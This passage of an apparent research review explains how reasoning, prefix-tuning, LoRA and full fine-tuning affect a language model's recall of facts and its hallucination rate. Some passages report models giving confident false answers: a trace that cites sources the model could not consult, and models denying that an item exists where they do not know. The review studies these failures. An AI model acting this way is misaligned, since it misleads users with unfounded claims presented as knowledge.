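Even the smaller drop may be partly a statistical effect. Success rates based on a few traces contain random error, and random error on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. Suppose false facts did no harm, the true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and each question had ten traces with only true facts. An ordinary regression line would then have a slope of about 0.83 instead of 1. With 50 such traces per question, the slope would be about 0.96, so random error may not explain the whole result. The average difference between the two success rates would be a more reliable measure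 than the slope.

The comparison also can't show that the false facts caused the wrong answers. A model may settle on a wrong answer first and then invent details to support it. A longer trace has more chances to include a false fact, and it may be longer because that attempt was going badly. The checker had instructions to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so it may have counted some obscure but true facts as false. People reviewed 20 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them, but that is a small sample.

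A better test would insert a false fact into a trace and let the model continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tried this with nine open-weight models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using problems in mathematics, science and logic. They took reasoning that had led to right answers, cut it off at one of five points, and added a false fact, a wrong step or irrelevant text. The models nearly always recovered, often after expressing doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". This result may not carry over to recalled facts, because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out whom someone married.

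Checking the facts in a trace can still be useful, whether false facts cause wrong answers or only accompany them. On SimpleQA-Verified, expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 30.2% when Gekhman and colleagues kept only traces that stated any facts, and to 31.3% when all the facts also had to be true. On EntityQuestions, it rose from 56.9% to 58.4% and then to 59.8%. Checking whether the facts are true requires web search, and anyone with web search could look up the answer instead. But more than half of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified came from keeping only traces that stated facts, which requires no search.

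### Why more reasoning can produce more false answers

Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared the answers of Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with thinking off and on:

| Model size (weights) | Right, thinking off | Right, thinking on | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
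|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% | 31.6% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 56.4% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 65.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Thinking helped overall, but the model with 8 billion weights lost nearly two right answers for every three it gained. The reasoning behind the lost answers often contained phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". The same sort of doubt helped models recover in mathematics, but Wang and colleagues suggest that when a model is unsure of a fact, further thinking adds no evidence and may lead it to confuse one name with another. Some answers would also change between two runs with thinking off, so comparing two such runs would show how many of the losses thinking causes.

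Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models reasoned on three factual tests. They agree that some reasoning can be better than none, but they found that longer reasoning seldom raised accuracy consistently. For example, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much with almost no change in accuracy. False answers became more common in several models, rising on SimpleQA by about 25 points for GPT-OSS-20B and by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini.

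Most of this increase came from models answering questions they had previously declined. Such questions accounted for 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's new false answers on SimpleQA at a higher reasoning setting. Where longer reasoning reduced false answers, it was usually because the model abstained more often. For example, in 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it abstained instead of finding the right one.

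A trace from GPT-OSS-20B shows how a model can turn a guess into a more confident answer without checking it. Asked when an AI society had honoured a researcher, the model first wrote "maybe in 2005", then mentioned sources it could not consult, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through short traces but only 17% of the way through long ones. The long traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer did not necessarily appear after fewer words, but the model wrote far more after it appeared.

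The effect on abstention is clearest when the model can't know the answer. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about items that appeared in the video game *Minecraft* after a cut-off date. Without retrieval, turning thinking on reduced correct abstentions by 14 points on average. The drop was statistically significant for eight of 13 models, and no model improved significantly. Most of the lost abstentions became claims that the item did not exist, and counting these denials as abstentions changes the result. Thinking therefore often seems to lead models to deny that an item exists instead of saying they don't know.

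Other comparisons are between different models, which makes the effect of reasoning harder to isolate. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its reasoning model o3 made more claims than the earlier o1, both true and false. On a test about people, accuracy rose from 47% with o1 to 59% with o3, and the hallucination rate rose from 16% to 33% (figures reproduced by Willison, 2025). If both are shares of all questions, the share left unanswered fell from 37% to 8%. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

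*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that in long answers, DeepSeek-R1 gave less detail than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning, yet a smaller share of R1's statements were true. But training a model to reason can change it in many ways besides making it write a trace. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) concluded that the effect on false answers depends on which training steps developers use.

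Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why longer reasoning has limited value for facts. For a question c with right answer A, let p be the trained model and R its final answer after any amount of reasoning. Then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p | c)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Reasoning can't make the final answer more informative about the truth than the weights are. It can still help when the weights hold a fact that the model fails to produce directly, which is the situation that Gekhman and colleagues describe. Once the model has found the facts within its reach, further reasoning mostly gives it more chances to guess.

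Recent scores for the strongest models also suggest that extra reasoning helps only slightly at the top effort settings. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question test, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right at its maximum effort and 66% at the setting below.

Longer reasoning helps more when the model can get new information. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 mini answered questions about hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left its accuracy unchanged and raised its false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

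## How do prefix-tuning and full fine-tuning differ, and which draws out more knowledge?

Reasoning gets more facts out of a model without changing it, but the model has to write more for every question. Developers can instead train it once on examples of the answers they want. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, whereas prefix-tuning leaves the weights alone and trains a short sequence of vectors that goes in front of the input. Prefix-tuning therefore seems to be the better tool for finding out what a model already knows, but the trained vectors can hold information of their own, so a right answer doesn't prove that the fact was in the weights.

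### What each method trains

Full fine-tuning continues what pretraining began. The developer collects inputs x with the outputs y that the model should give, and training adjusts the weights φ to make those outputs as probable as possible. In symbols, it maximises

Σ log p_φ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the outputs. The result is a second complete model, so a developer with a hundred tasks has to store a hundred copies.

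Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, proposed a way to avoid this. Their method works through attention, the part of each layer where tokens exchange information. Every layer computes three vectors for each token, known as its query, key and value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more the second token's value contributes to the first token's output. A prefix adds keys and values that don't come from any token:

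1. The developer chooses a prefix length, such as ten positions. Each position gets one trainable key vector and one trainable value vector in every layer.
2. The model reads the input as usual, but in each layer its tokens can also attend to the prefix, as if ten extra words stood in front of the text.
3. Training maximises the same sum as in full fine-tuning. The weights φ stay fixed, and only the prefix vectors change.
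4. The developer saves the prefix and loads it in front of the same frozen model whenever the task comes up.

The medium-sized GPT-2 in their experiments has 24 layers, and each key or value consists of 1,024 numbers. A prefix of length 10 therefore contains

24 layers × 2 vectors × 1,024 numbers × 10 positions = 491,520 numbers

which is about 0.14% of the model's 345 million weights.

Training these numbers directly was unstable. Li and Liang instead trained a smaller table, with 512 numbers per position, together with a neural network that expands each row into the 49,152 numbers the position needs. After training, they kept the prefix and discarded the network. The 0.14% figure therefore counts only the numbers a developer stores. Training adjusts many more, because even a single layer that turns 512 numbers into 49,152 has about 25 million weights. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024),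 Le, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the network helps because it gives the keys and values a shared structure, so training needs fewer examples.

Two related methods are easy to confuse with prefix-tuning. Prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant described in 2021, trains vectors only at the input, where the word vectors normally go, and leaves the frozen layers to compute the rest. OptiPrompt did much the same for BERT. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, doesn't add anything to the input. As *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains, it learns a correction to a frozen weight matrix W in the form of two thin matrices:

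W′ = W + AB

If W has m rows and n columns, A has m rows and r columns, and B has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, and a small rank keeps the correction small. For the medium GPT-2, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What training produces | Numbers to store per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | New values for all the weights | 345 million |
| LoRA, rank 8, on the query and value matrices | Two thin matrices for each of 48 weight matrices | 786,432 |
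| Prefix-tuning, length 10 | Keys and values in all 24 layers | 491,520 |
| Prompt tuning, length 10 | Vectors at the input only | 10,240 |

Li and Liang tested the methods mainly on turning tables of data into sentences. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences on a scale of 0 to 100. On restaurant descriptions, the full prefix scored 69.7 and full fine-tuning 68.2. Training ten vectors at the input alone gave 62.2, and doubling their number didn't help. Full fine-tuning did better at summarising news articles. But with only 50 to 500 training examples, prefix-tuning led by an average of 2.9 points on the restaurant data. Prefix-tuning also scored higher on subjects missing from the training examples, with 45.6 against 27.7 for the medium GPT-2 and 47.7 against 43.1 for the large one.

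In one low-data example, the table gave a coffee shop's customer rating as average. The fine-tuned model described it as low, while the prefix-tuned model got it right. Such results favour prefix-tuning when examples are scarce. But because the input contained all the facts, the results show how well a model uses facts it is given, which may have little to do with how well it recalls facts from training.

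### What a prefix can't change

The attention formula puts a limit on what a prefix can do. Within one attention calculation, token i gives token j the share

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Zᵢ

where q is a query, k is a key, d is the length of the key vectors, and Zᵢ is the sum of the same exponentials over all the input tokens, so that the shares add up to 1. The output for token i is the average of the values v, weighted by these shares:

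tᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Now add one prefix position with key k* and value v*. The top of the fraction stays the same for every input token, but the bottom gains the term exp(qᵢ · k* / √d). If αᵢ is the share that now goes to the prefix, every other share shrinks by the same factor:

a′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ) aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ + αᵢ v*

Suppose a token gave 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three words. If a prefix takes half of its attention, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, whatever the prefix contains, because the prefix only mixes a fixed vector into the output. A longer prefix mixes in several such vectors but doesn't change the ratios between the words. Full fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so it can make the token attend mostly to the third word.

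Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derived this result in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and tested its consequences on small models. They trained one model to sort ten digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning reached 0% because the model still searched for the smallest digits first. They trained a second model on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two. Its input didn't indicate which task to do, and a prefix that selected one task brought accuracy to between 90% and 98%.

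A prefix could also combine skills. With one, a deeper model pretrained on the same four tasks learned to sort the digits and then add one, with 93% accuracy. But when the task was to count how often each digit occurred, a prefix scored no more than 1%. LoRA reached 92% with exactly as many trained parameters, so the prefix's small size can't explain the failure. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes readily bring out skills from pretraining but may be unable to teach entirely new ones. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) likewise argue from a Bayesian theory that some limits of prompting disappear only when training changes the weights.

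The limit is less strict in a model with many layers. The vector that a prefix mixes into one layer's output affects the queries and keys of the next layer, so attention can change there. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Up to a constant factor, the match between tokens i and j in the second layer becomes

αᵢαⱼ v*ᵀHv* + (1 − αᵢ)αⱼ tᵢᵀHv* + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) v*ᵀHtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ

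where H is the frozen matrix that compares queries with keys. The middle two terms let the prefix make the layer favour some tokens over others. But only the last term compares the contents of the two tokens with each other, and it does so through the same H as before. Full fine-tuning can change H itself.

Real models have further calculations between these layers, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to large models. In the abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, they first called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but changed "strictly" to "potentially" in the April 2024 version. They also mention their later work, in which a model with suitable weights can approximate any function given the right prefix. How much a prefix can do therefore depends on the model.

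### Can a prefix hold new facts?

The toy experiments test skills such as sorting, and facts may behave differently. A prefix can supply a fact without redirecting attention, because the value vectors it mixes in can carry the information. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) uses prefixes in this way. When a model reads a long document, it has to keep the keys and values of every token in memory. *Cartridges* trains a much smaller set to replace them, which amounts to a prefix for that document.

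A prefix trained only to predict the document's next tokens memorised the text perfectly, using 107 times less memory than putting the text in the prompt. The model could then recite the text but answered other questions about it badly. Results improved when the model generated questions about the document and answered them with the text in its prompt, and the prefix was then trained to reproduce those answers. On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, this worked as well as putting the text in the prompt and used 38.6 times less memory on average. It also worked better than storing the document with LoRA.

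A prefix can therefore hold facts that the frozen model never learned. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) found that in these trained prefixes, the keys mostly direct attention to the prefix and the values carry most of the content. This agrees with the formula, since storing a document doesn't require changing how the input tokens attend to one another.

A developer who measures a model's knowledge by training and testing a prefix on the same facts learns almost nothing about the weights. Testing on different facts is much better, though the prefix may still have learned the most common answer. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li and colleagues trained a prefix on a GPT-2 with random weights, and it still scored well above chance, apparently for this reason.

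### Why prefixes fell out of favour

Prefix-tuning is now rarely used with current models. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubt that fixed attention patterns are the reason. They found that in deep models a prefix can change attention considerably and still perform badly. This suggests another cause, but it doesn't contradict Petrov and colleagues, whose derivation that relative attention is fixed applies only within a layer.

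Wang and colleagues blame the competition between the prefix and the input. If every position attracted equal attention, a ten-position prefix would get 10% of it in front of a 90-token question but only 0.1% in front of a 9,990-token document. A longer prefix would have more influence on the document, but it could drown out a short question. PrefixMemory-Tuning removes the competition by taking the prefix out of the attention formula:

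t′ᵢ = tᵢ + f(qᵢ)ᵀM

Here M is a trained matrix and f is a simple fixed function of the token's query. The input keeps all of its attention, and the added term no longer shrinks as the text gets longer. The term can also vary more from token to token because it depends on the query through the whole matrix M.

The redesign, PrefixMemory-Tuning, averaged 70.0% accuracy across six combinations of three classification tasks and two models, from the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with a single training example per class. LoRA averaged 61.9%, full fine-tuning 60.6% and ordinary prefix-tuning 40.6%. The advantage that Li and Liang saw for prefix-tuning with few examples did not carry over to these models and tasks. PrefixMemory-Tuning also beat LoRA in tests of mathematics and of following people's preferences. None of these tests isolates the recall of stored facts, so it is unclear whether the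 redesign would draw out more knowledge or just teach tasks more efficiently.

### Supplying facts for a conversation

*Eliciting Knowledge from Large Pre-Trained Models for Unsupervised Knowledge-Grounded Conversation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the most direct comparison of prefix-tuning and full fine-tuning as ways of getting facts out of a model. It uses Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of about 22,000 conversations in which one person, the "wizard", can look things up in Wikipedia and the other can't. The model sees the conversation so far and, without access to Wikipedia, has to write the piece of knowledge that the wizard used next.

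They tuned several sizes of T5, which had learned from web text, and of DialoGPT, which had learned from conversations. The prefixes had five positions. The score is an F1 based on single words, so it measures how far the words in the model's sentence overlap with those in the wizard's source. Some test conversations were about topics that also came up in training ("seen") and others were about new topics ("unseen"):

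| Model | Weights | Fine-tuning, seen | Prefix, seen | Fine-tuning, unseen | Prefix, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large with random weights | 737 million | 0.253 | 0.131 | 0.104 | 0.125 |
| T5-small | 60 million | 0.252 | 0.214 | 0.180 | 0.172 |
| T5-large | 737 million | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.194 | 0.158 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 0.268 | 0.263 | 0.205 | 0.181 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | not tested | 0.265 | not tested | 0.187 |
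| DialoGPT-small | 124 million | 0.236 | 0.304 | 0.159 | 0.146 |
| DialoGPT-large | 774 million | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.171 | 0.161 |

Full fine-tuning outperformed prefix-tuning in nearly every comparison. Li and colleagues say that the gap closes as models grow, but this is true mainly of seen topics. On unseen topics, prefix-tuning trailed by 0.008 with T5-small and by 0.025 with T5-XL.

The first row shows why the unseen topics matter more. A T5 with random weights contains no knowledge from pretraining, yet full fine-tuning brought its score to 0.253 on seen topics, almost as high as the pretrained T5-large. Most of the score on seen topics can therefore come from the training conversations. On unseen topics, pretraining raised the score of the fully fine-tuned T5-large by 0.090 and that of the prefix-tuned version by only 0.033. This is the best evidence in the experiment that full fine-tuning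 drew more out of the pretrained weights. Size helped surprisingly little. T5-XL has fifty times as many weights as T5-small but scored only about 0.026 higher after fine-tuning.

Word overlap can't show whether a sentence is true, and a good suggestion may differ completely from the one the wizard chose. Li and colleagues therefore had three people check 100 outputs from each test set, 200 in all, and took the majority verdict. The outputs came from the fine-tuned DialoGPT-large. The checkers asked up to three questions about each one:

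- Is it related to the conversation?
- Does it contain a fact that someone could verify?
- If so, does the evidence support it, refute it or leave the matter open?

They labeled supported statements "explicit" if one source was enough and "implicit" if it took several. If the evidence didn't settle whether a statement was true, they marked it as agreeing with common sense, contradicting it, or impossible to judge by common sense.

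About 90% of the outputs were related to the conversation, and all of them contained something to verify. Most were supported, and about 10% were refuted. With 100 outputs per test set, a measured rate of 10% could reflect a true rate from about 5% to 18%. Between 39% and 57% of the unsettled statements agreed with common sense.

A statement can get that last label and still be false. The paper's example of a statement that agrees with common sense is that bowling is an Olympic sport, but bowling has never been a medal event. Its example of a refuted statement, that the dog was the first species to be domesticated, is the standard view among archaeologists. A few doubtful labels don't overturn the result, but they make the 10% a rough estimate of the share of false statements rather than an upper limit.

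More than half of the supported statements were implicit, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model can combine scattered facts. However, one of their examples, a sentence about the television series *The Walking Dead*, reads like the opening of an encyclopaedia article, and the model may have memorised it whole. The human evaluators also checked T5-XXL with a prefix. Its results were similar, but it produced a few outputs with nothing to verify and more statements that were hard to verify. We can't attribute these differences to the prefix, because the two models also differ in size and training text.

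### Using the facts only as a hint

Because of the false statements, Li and colleagues did not let the generated text into the conversation directly. They used it to help a dialogue system choose among passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The system normally gives each passage z a probability based on the conversation h. They multiplied this by a second probability, based on how similar the passage is to the generated text g:

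new score of z = P(z | h) × P(z | g)

Suppose the system scores two passages 0.5 and 0.3, and their similarity scores with the generated text are 0.2 and 0.6. Multiplying each pair gives new scores of 0.10 and 0.18, so the second passage now ranks higher. A false statement in the generated text can still push the system towards the wrong passage, but it can't enter the reply directly because the reply is based on the retrieved text.

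The system then drafted a reply from each passage and raised the scores of passages that made their replies probable. Li and colleagues also added random noise to the choice of passages during training. Otherwise the system would have learned to rely too much on its choices, because the right passage was among its top candidates 90.3% of the time in training but only 68.1% in testing.

The scheme is a sensible way to use unreliable text, but its measured benefit was small. The word overlap between the system's replies and the human ones rose from 0.207 to 0.211 on seen topics and from 0.196 to 0.203 on unseen ones. On unseen topics, all of this gain came from the noise in training. Adding the generated text and the drafted replies only increased how much of the wizard's source text appeared in the replies. People found false statements in 3.9% of replies on unseen topics, down from 9.6%,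 but in a sample of about 100 that is roughly four replies instead of ten. They also rated the same replies as less coherent and less engaging.

### Fine-tuning against prompt search

Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021), in *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned all of BERT-base on the training facts used for AutoPrompt, up to 1,000 for each of 41 relations. On LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of plain facts, the fine-tuned model got 48.4% of the test facts right, compared with 43.3% for AutoPrompt and 31.1% for the untuned model with hand-written prompts.

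They presented this as a win for fine-tuning over prompt search. But OptiPrompt, from the same year, got 48.6% from a frozen BERT. On the version of LAMA without names that give the answer away, the scores are again almost equal, at 39.1% for fine-tuning and 38.4% for OptiPrompt. Changing every weight in BERT therefore gained practically nothing over training a few input vectors for each relation.

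Fine-tuning made wording matter less. With bare prompts such as "Albert Einstein place of birth ___", the untuned BERT got 6.4% right. After fine-tuning on such prompts, it did as well as with full sentences. Training on about 50 facts per relation was enough to reach 44%, but training on ten gave 24%, which was lower than the untuned model's score with full sentences.

Fichtel and colleagues also trained 41 more models, each without examples of one relation, and tested each model on the relation it had missed. Some relations still improved, such as "subclass of", where accuracy rose from 30.7% to 48.2%. But the 41 results average 30.5%, slightly lower than for the untuned BERT. On average, fine-tuning helped only when BERT had seen other facts of the same kind, so it did not give BERT a general ability to produce its facts. This would also happen if BERT were learning the typical answers.

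Continents are a clear case. BERT got 25.4% of them right before fine-tuning, 80.4% after full training, and 3.6% after training without continent examples. Always answering "Antarctica" would get 72%. But fine-tuning raised accuracy on citizenship from zero to 47.4%, at least partly by teaching BERT to name the country instead of the nationality. In such cases, it may well have let BERT express facts it already held.

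Fine-tuning made some facts harder to retrieve. When asked which country a city is the capital of, the untuned BERT was right 73.8% of the time and the fine-tuned one 51.5%. Accuracy on places of birth also fell slightly. An average gain can hide losses on facts that the original model could already produce.

### Is LoRA enough for facts?

LoRA is now the usual choice for developers who want to use fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning requires, and recent studies mostly compare these two methods. They usually measure how well a model learns new facts, rather than how well it draws out facts it already holds, and their results disagree.

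In *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Llama 2 model was trained on a history book and then tested on it with multiple-choice questions. It scored 29.4% with LoRA and 30.4% with full fine-tuning, a difference too small to mean much. (The paper's own method, MiCA, scored 39.2%.) The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger difference when Qwen3-8B was trained to play fictional characters. With LoRA, the model easily learned the format of the dialogues but took in little about the characters' worlds. A higher learning rate helped it learn more, but it also overfitted, and the team chose full fine-tuning.

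In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 178 official clinical guidelines, which four other models had rewritten in several styles. Half of the guidelines appeared in training only as rewritten text, without any questions and answers. On open questions about this half, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 86.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model without this training, scored 80.0%. They chose full fine-tuning over LoRA to store as much of the guidelines as possible, although they say LoRA reduces forgetting.

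LoRA's rank probably explains some of the disagreement. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs with ranks from 2 to 1,024 to store invented phone numbers and deliberately false facts. Higher ranks stored more, but at every rank accuracy fell once there was too much to store. Training on questions and answers also worked much better than training on the raw text. If a LoRA fails to learn a set of facts, its rank may be too low, or it may have been trained on the wrong kind of text.

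*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues that found similar results. With Llama 2 7B, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning both in further pretraining and in learning to follow instructions. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in learning to follow instructions but not in further pretraining.

So storing a large body of facts seems to take more capacity than changing how a model behaves. This fits the last stage of the work by Abonizio and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a rank-32 LoRA on true-or-false questions once the guidelines were in the weights. Accuracy on these questions rose from 71.1% to 83.9%, but accuracy on the open questions hardly changed. If drawing out stored facts mostly means changing behaviour, a small LoRA or a prefix may be enough. The near tie between OptiPrompt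 and a fully fine-tuned BERT supports this, but full fine-tuning did better in the conversation experiment, which counts against it.

### Choosing a method, and what it may damage

The safest way to find out what a model already knows is to keep its weights frozen and train a small set of added parameters on facts that are not in the test. The controls that make a prompt search fair apply here too, and it also helps to test relations that were absent from the training data. Full fine-tuning is usually the better choice for a developer who only wants the most correct answers and has plenty of examples. LoRA is a reasonable first attempt when memory is limited. Prefixes are still attractive for serving many users from one model, because each user needs only a small file and the software can process their requests together.

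Full fine-tuning can also overwrite knowledge and skills unrelated to the new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several language tasks in a row. Its scores on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because BERT had learned each task better to begin with. These tasks did not test factual recall, so the figures may differ for stored facts.

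Removing a prefix, or a LoRA that hasn't been merged into the weights, restores the original model exactly. While in place, however, either can do as much harm as a change to the weights. With a prefix, the toy model of Petrov and colleagues could do almost nothing but the selected task, and the document prefixes trained only to predict text made a model worse at answering questions. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reports that the more new facts a Llama 3.1 model learned through LoRA, the lower it scored on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Full fine-tuning carries a similar risk. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that learning new facts can make a model hallucinate about old ones.

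## Does further training draw out facts or teach a model to invent them?

When developers fine-tune a model on questions and answers, the model already knows some of the facts in the answers but not others. Several researchers, including Leo Gao in 2021 and John Schulman in 2023, suspected that training on known facts gives the model practice in producing what it knows, while training on unknown facts teaches it to state things without grounds, which might become a habit. Zhou and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2023, that models learn almost everything in pretraining and fine-tuning mainly teaches them a style. Their evidence was a competitive assistant that they had fine-tuned on only 1,000 good examples.

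### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the suspicion on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used 12 kinds of question from EntityQuestions, such as where a place is. To find out what the model knew beforehand, they asked each question ten times, each time after four different worked examples. Each time they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which made 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

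| Group | Which answers were right | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer, every time | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer, some of the time | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random samples | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
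| Unknown | None | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to then the unknown facts had done no harm, since leaving them out gave almost the same accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the more unknown facts there were, the worse it did on the test. A simple formula fitted the results well:

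test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown facts learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for this mix fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% at the end. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving ungrounded answers.

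They also trained the model on one group of facts at a time:

| Training facts | Test accuracy at its best | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known test facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model lost nearly half of the facts it had known best. Training on facts it sometimes got wrong was the most useful. It raised accuracy on other questions of that kind to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on the facts it knew best. So fine-tuning can draw out knowledge as well as teach a style.

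The label "unknown" is a little too strong, because a model may hold a fact that doesn't appear in any of 170 answers. *Inside-Out* reports cases where a fact the model held didn't appear even in 1,000 answers. But none of the fine-tuned models answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, so if those facts were in the weights, this training didn't bring them out.

### Facts that a model can recite but not recall

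Fine-tuning can also fail to draw out facts that a model has memorised perfectly. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked the same questions about the other half, whom the models could have learned about only from the biographies.

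| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Right answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, in the same order | 41% |
| One, with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and in different orders | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the model could continue the text almost perfectly but answered hardly any questions. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because these always came straight after the name. Using a larger model, training for up to 1,350 passes through the biographies, and trying many settings of LoRA and full fine-tuning did not solve the problem.

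To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier for the employer was right at most about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding sentences, as if it had learned that someone born on that date who went to MIT works for Meta. If so, a question that gives only the person's name lacks the details the model needs to recall the employer. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right once the model had read the person's name.

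The model has encoded these facts, since it reproduces them in their original context, but fine-tuning couldn't teach it to recall them. When the researchers mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining rather than leaving them for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Adding varied biographies for some people also improved recall of facts about people who had only one.

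Real facts seldom appear in only one wording, so the result probably matters most for rare facts. The model also had to answer immediately. If it had first recited the biography, as in the RECITE method, the employer's name would have been in its own text, and it might then have answered correctly. Other kinds of elicitation may therefore draw out facts that fine-tuning can't.

### Why little-known facts do harm

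Fine-tuning can damage a model's recall even when the model has already seen the training facts. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, showed this first in a simulation where the model had seen every fact in pretraining, some often and others rarely. Fine-tuning on the rare facts gave worse results than fine-tuning on the common ones.

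They then tested a real model with questions about countries, sports and occupations. For training, they kept only the questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and divided them by how popular the subject was. The popular half included the footballer Matty Blair, and the other half included the much more obscure Patrick Edema. Both halves therefore had the same answers but different subjects. The test questions all had other answers. Accuracy was 20.1% without fine-tuning, 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the obscure half. Surprisingly, training on the popular half helped most with the less popular test subjects.

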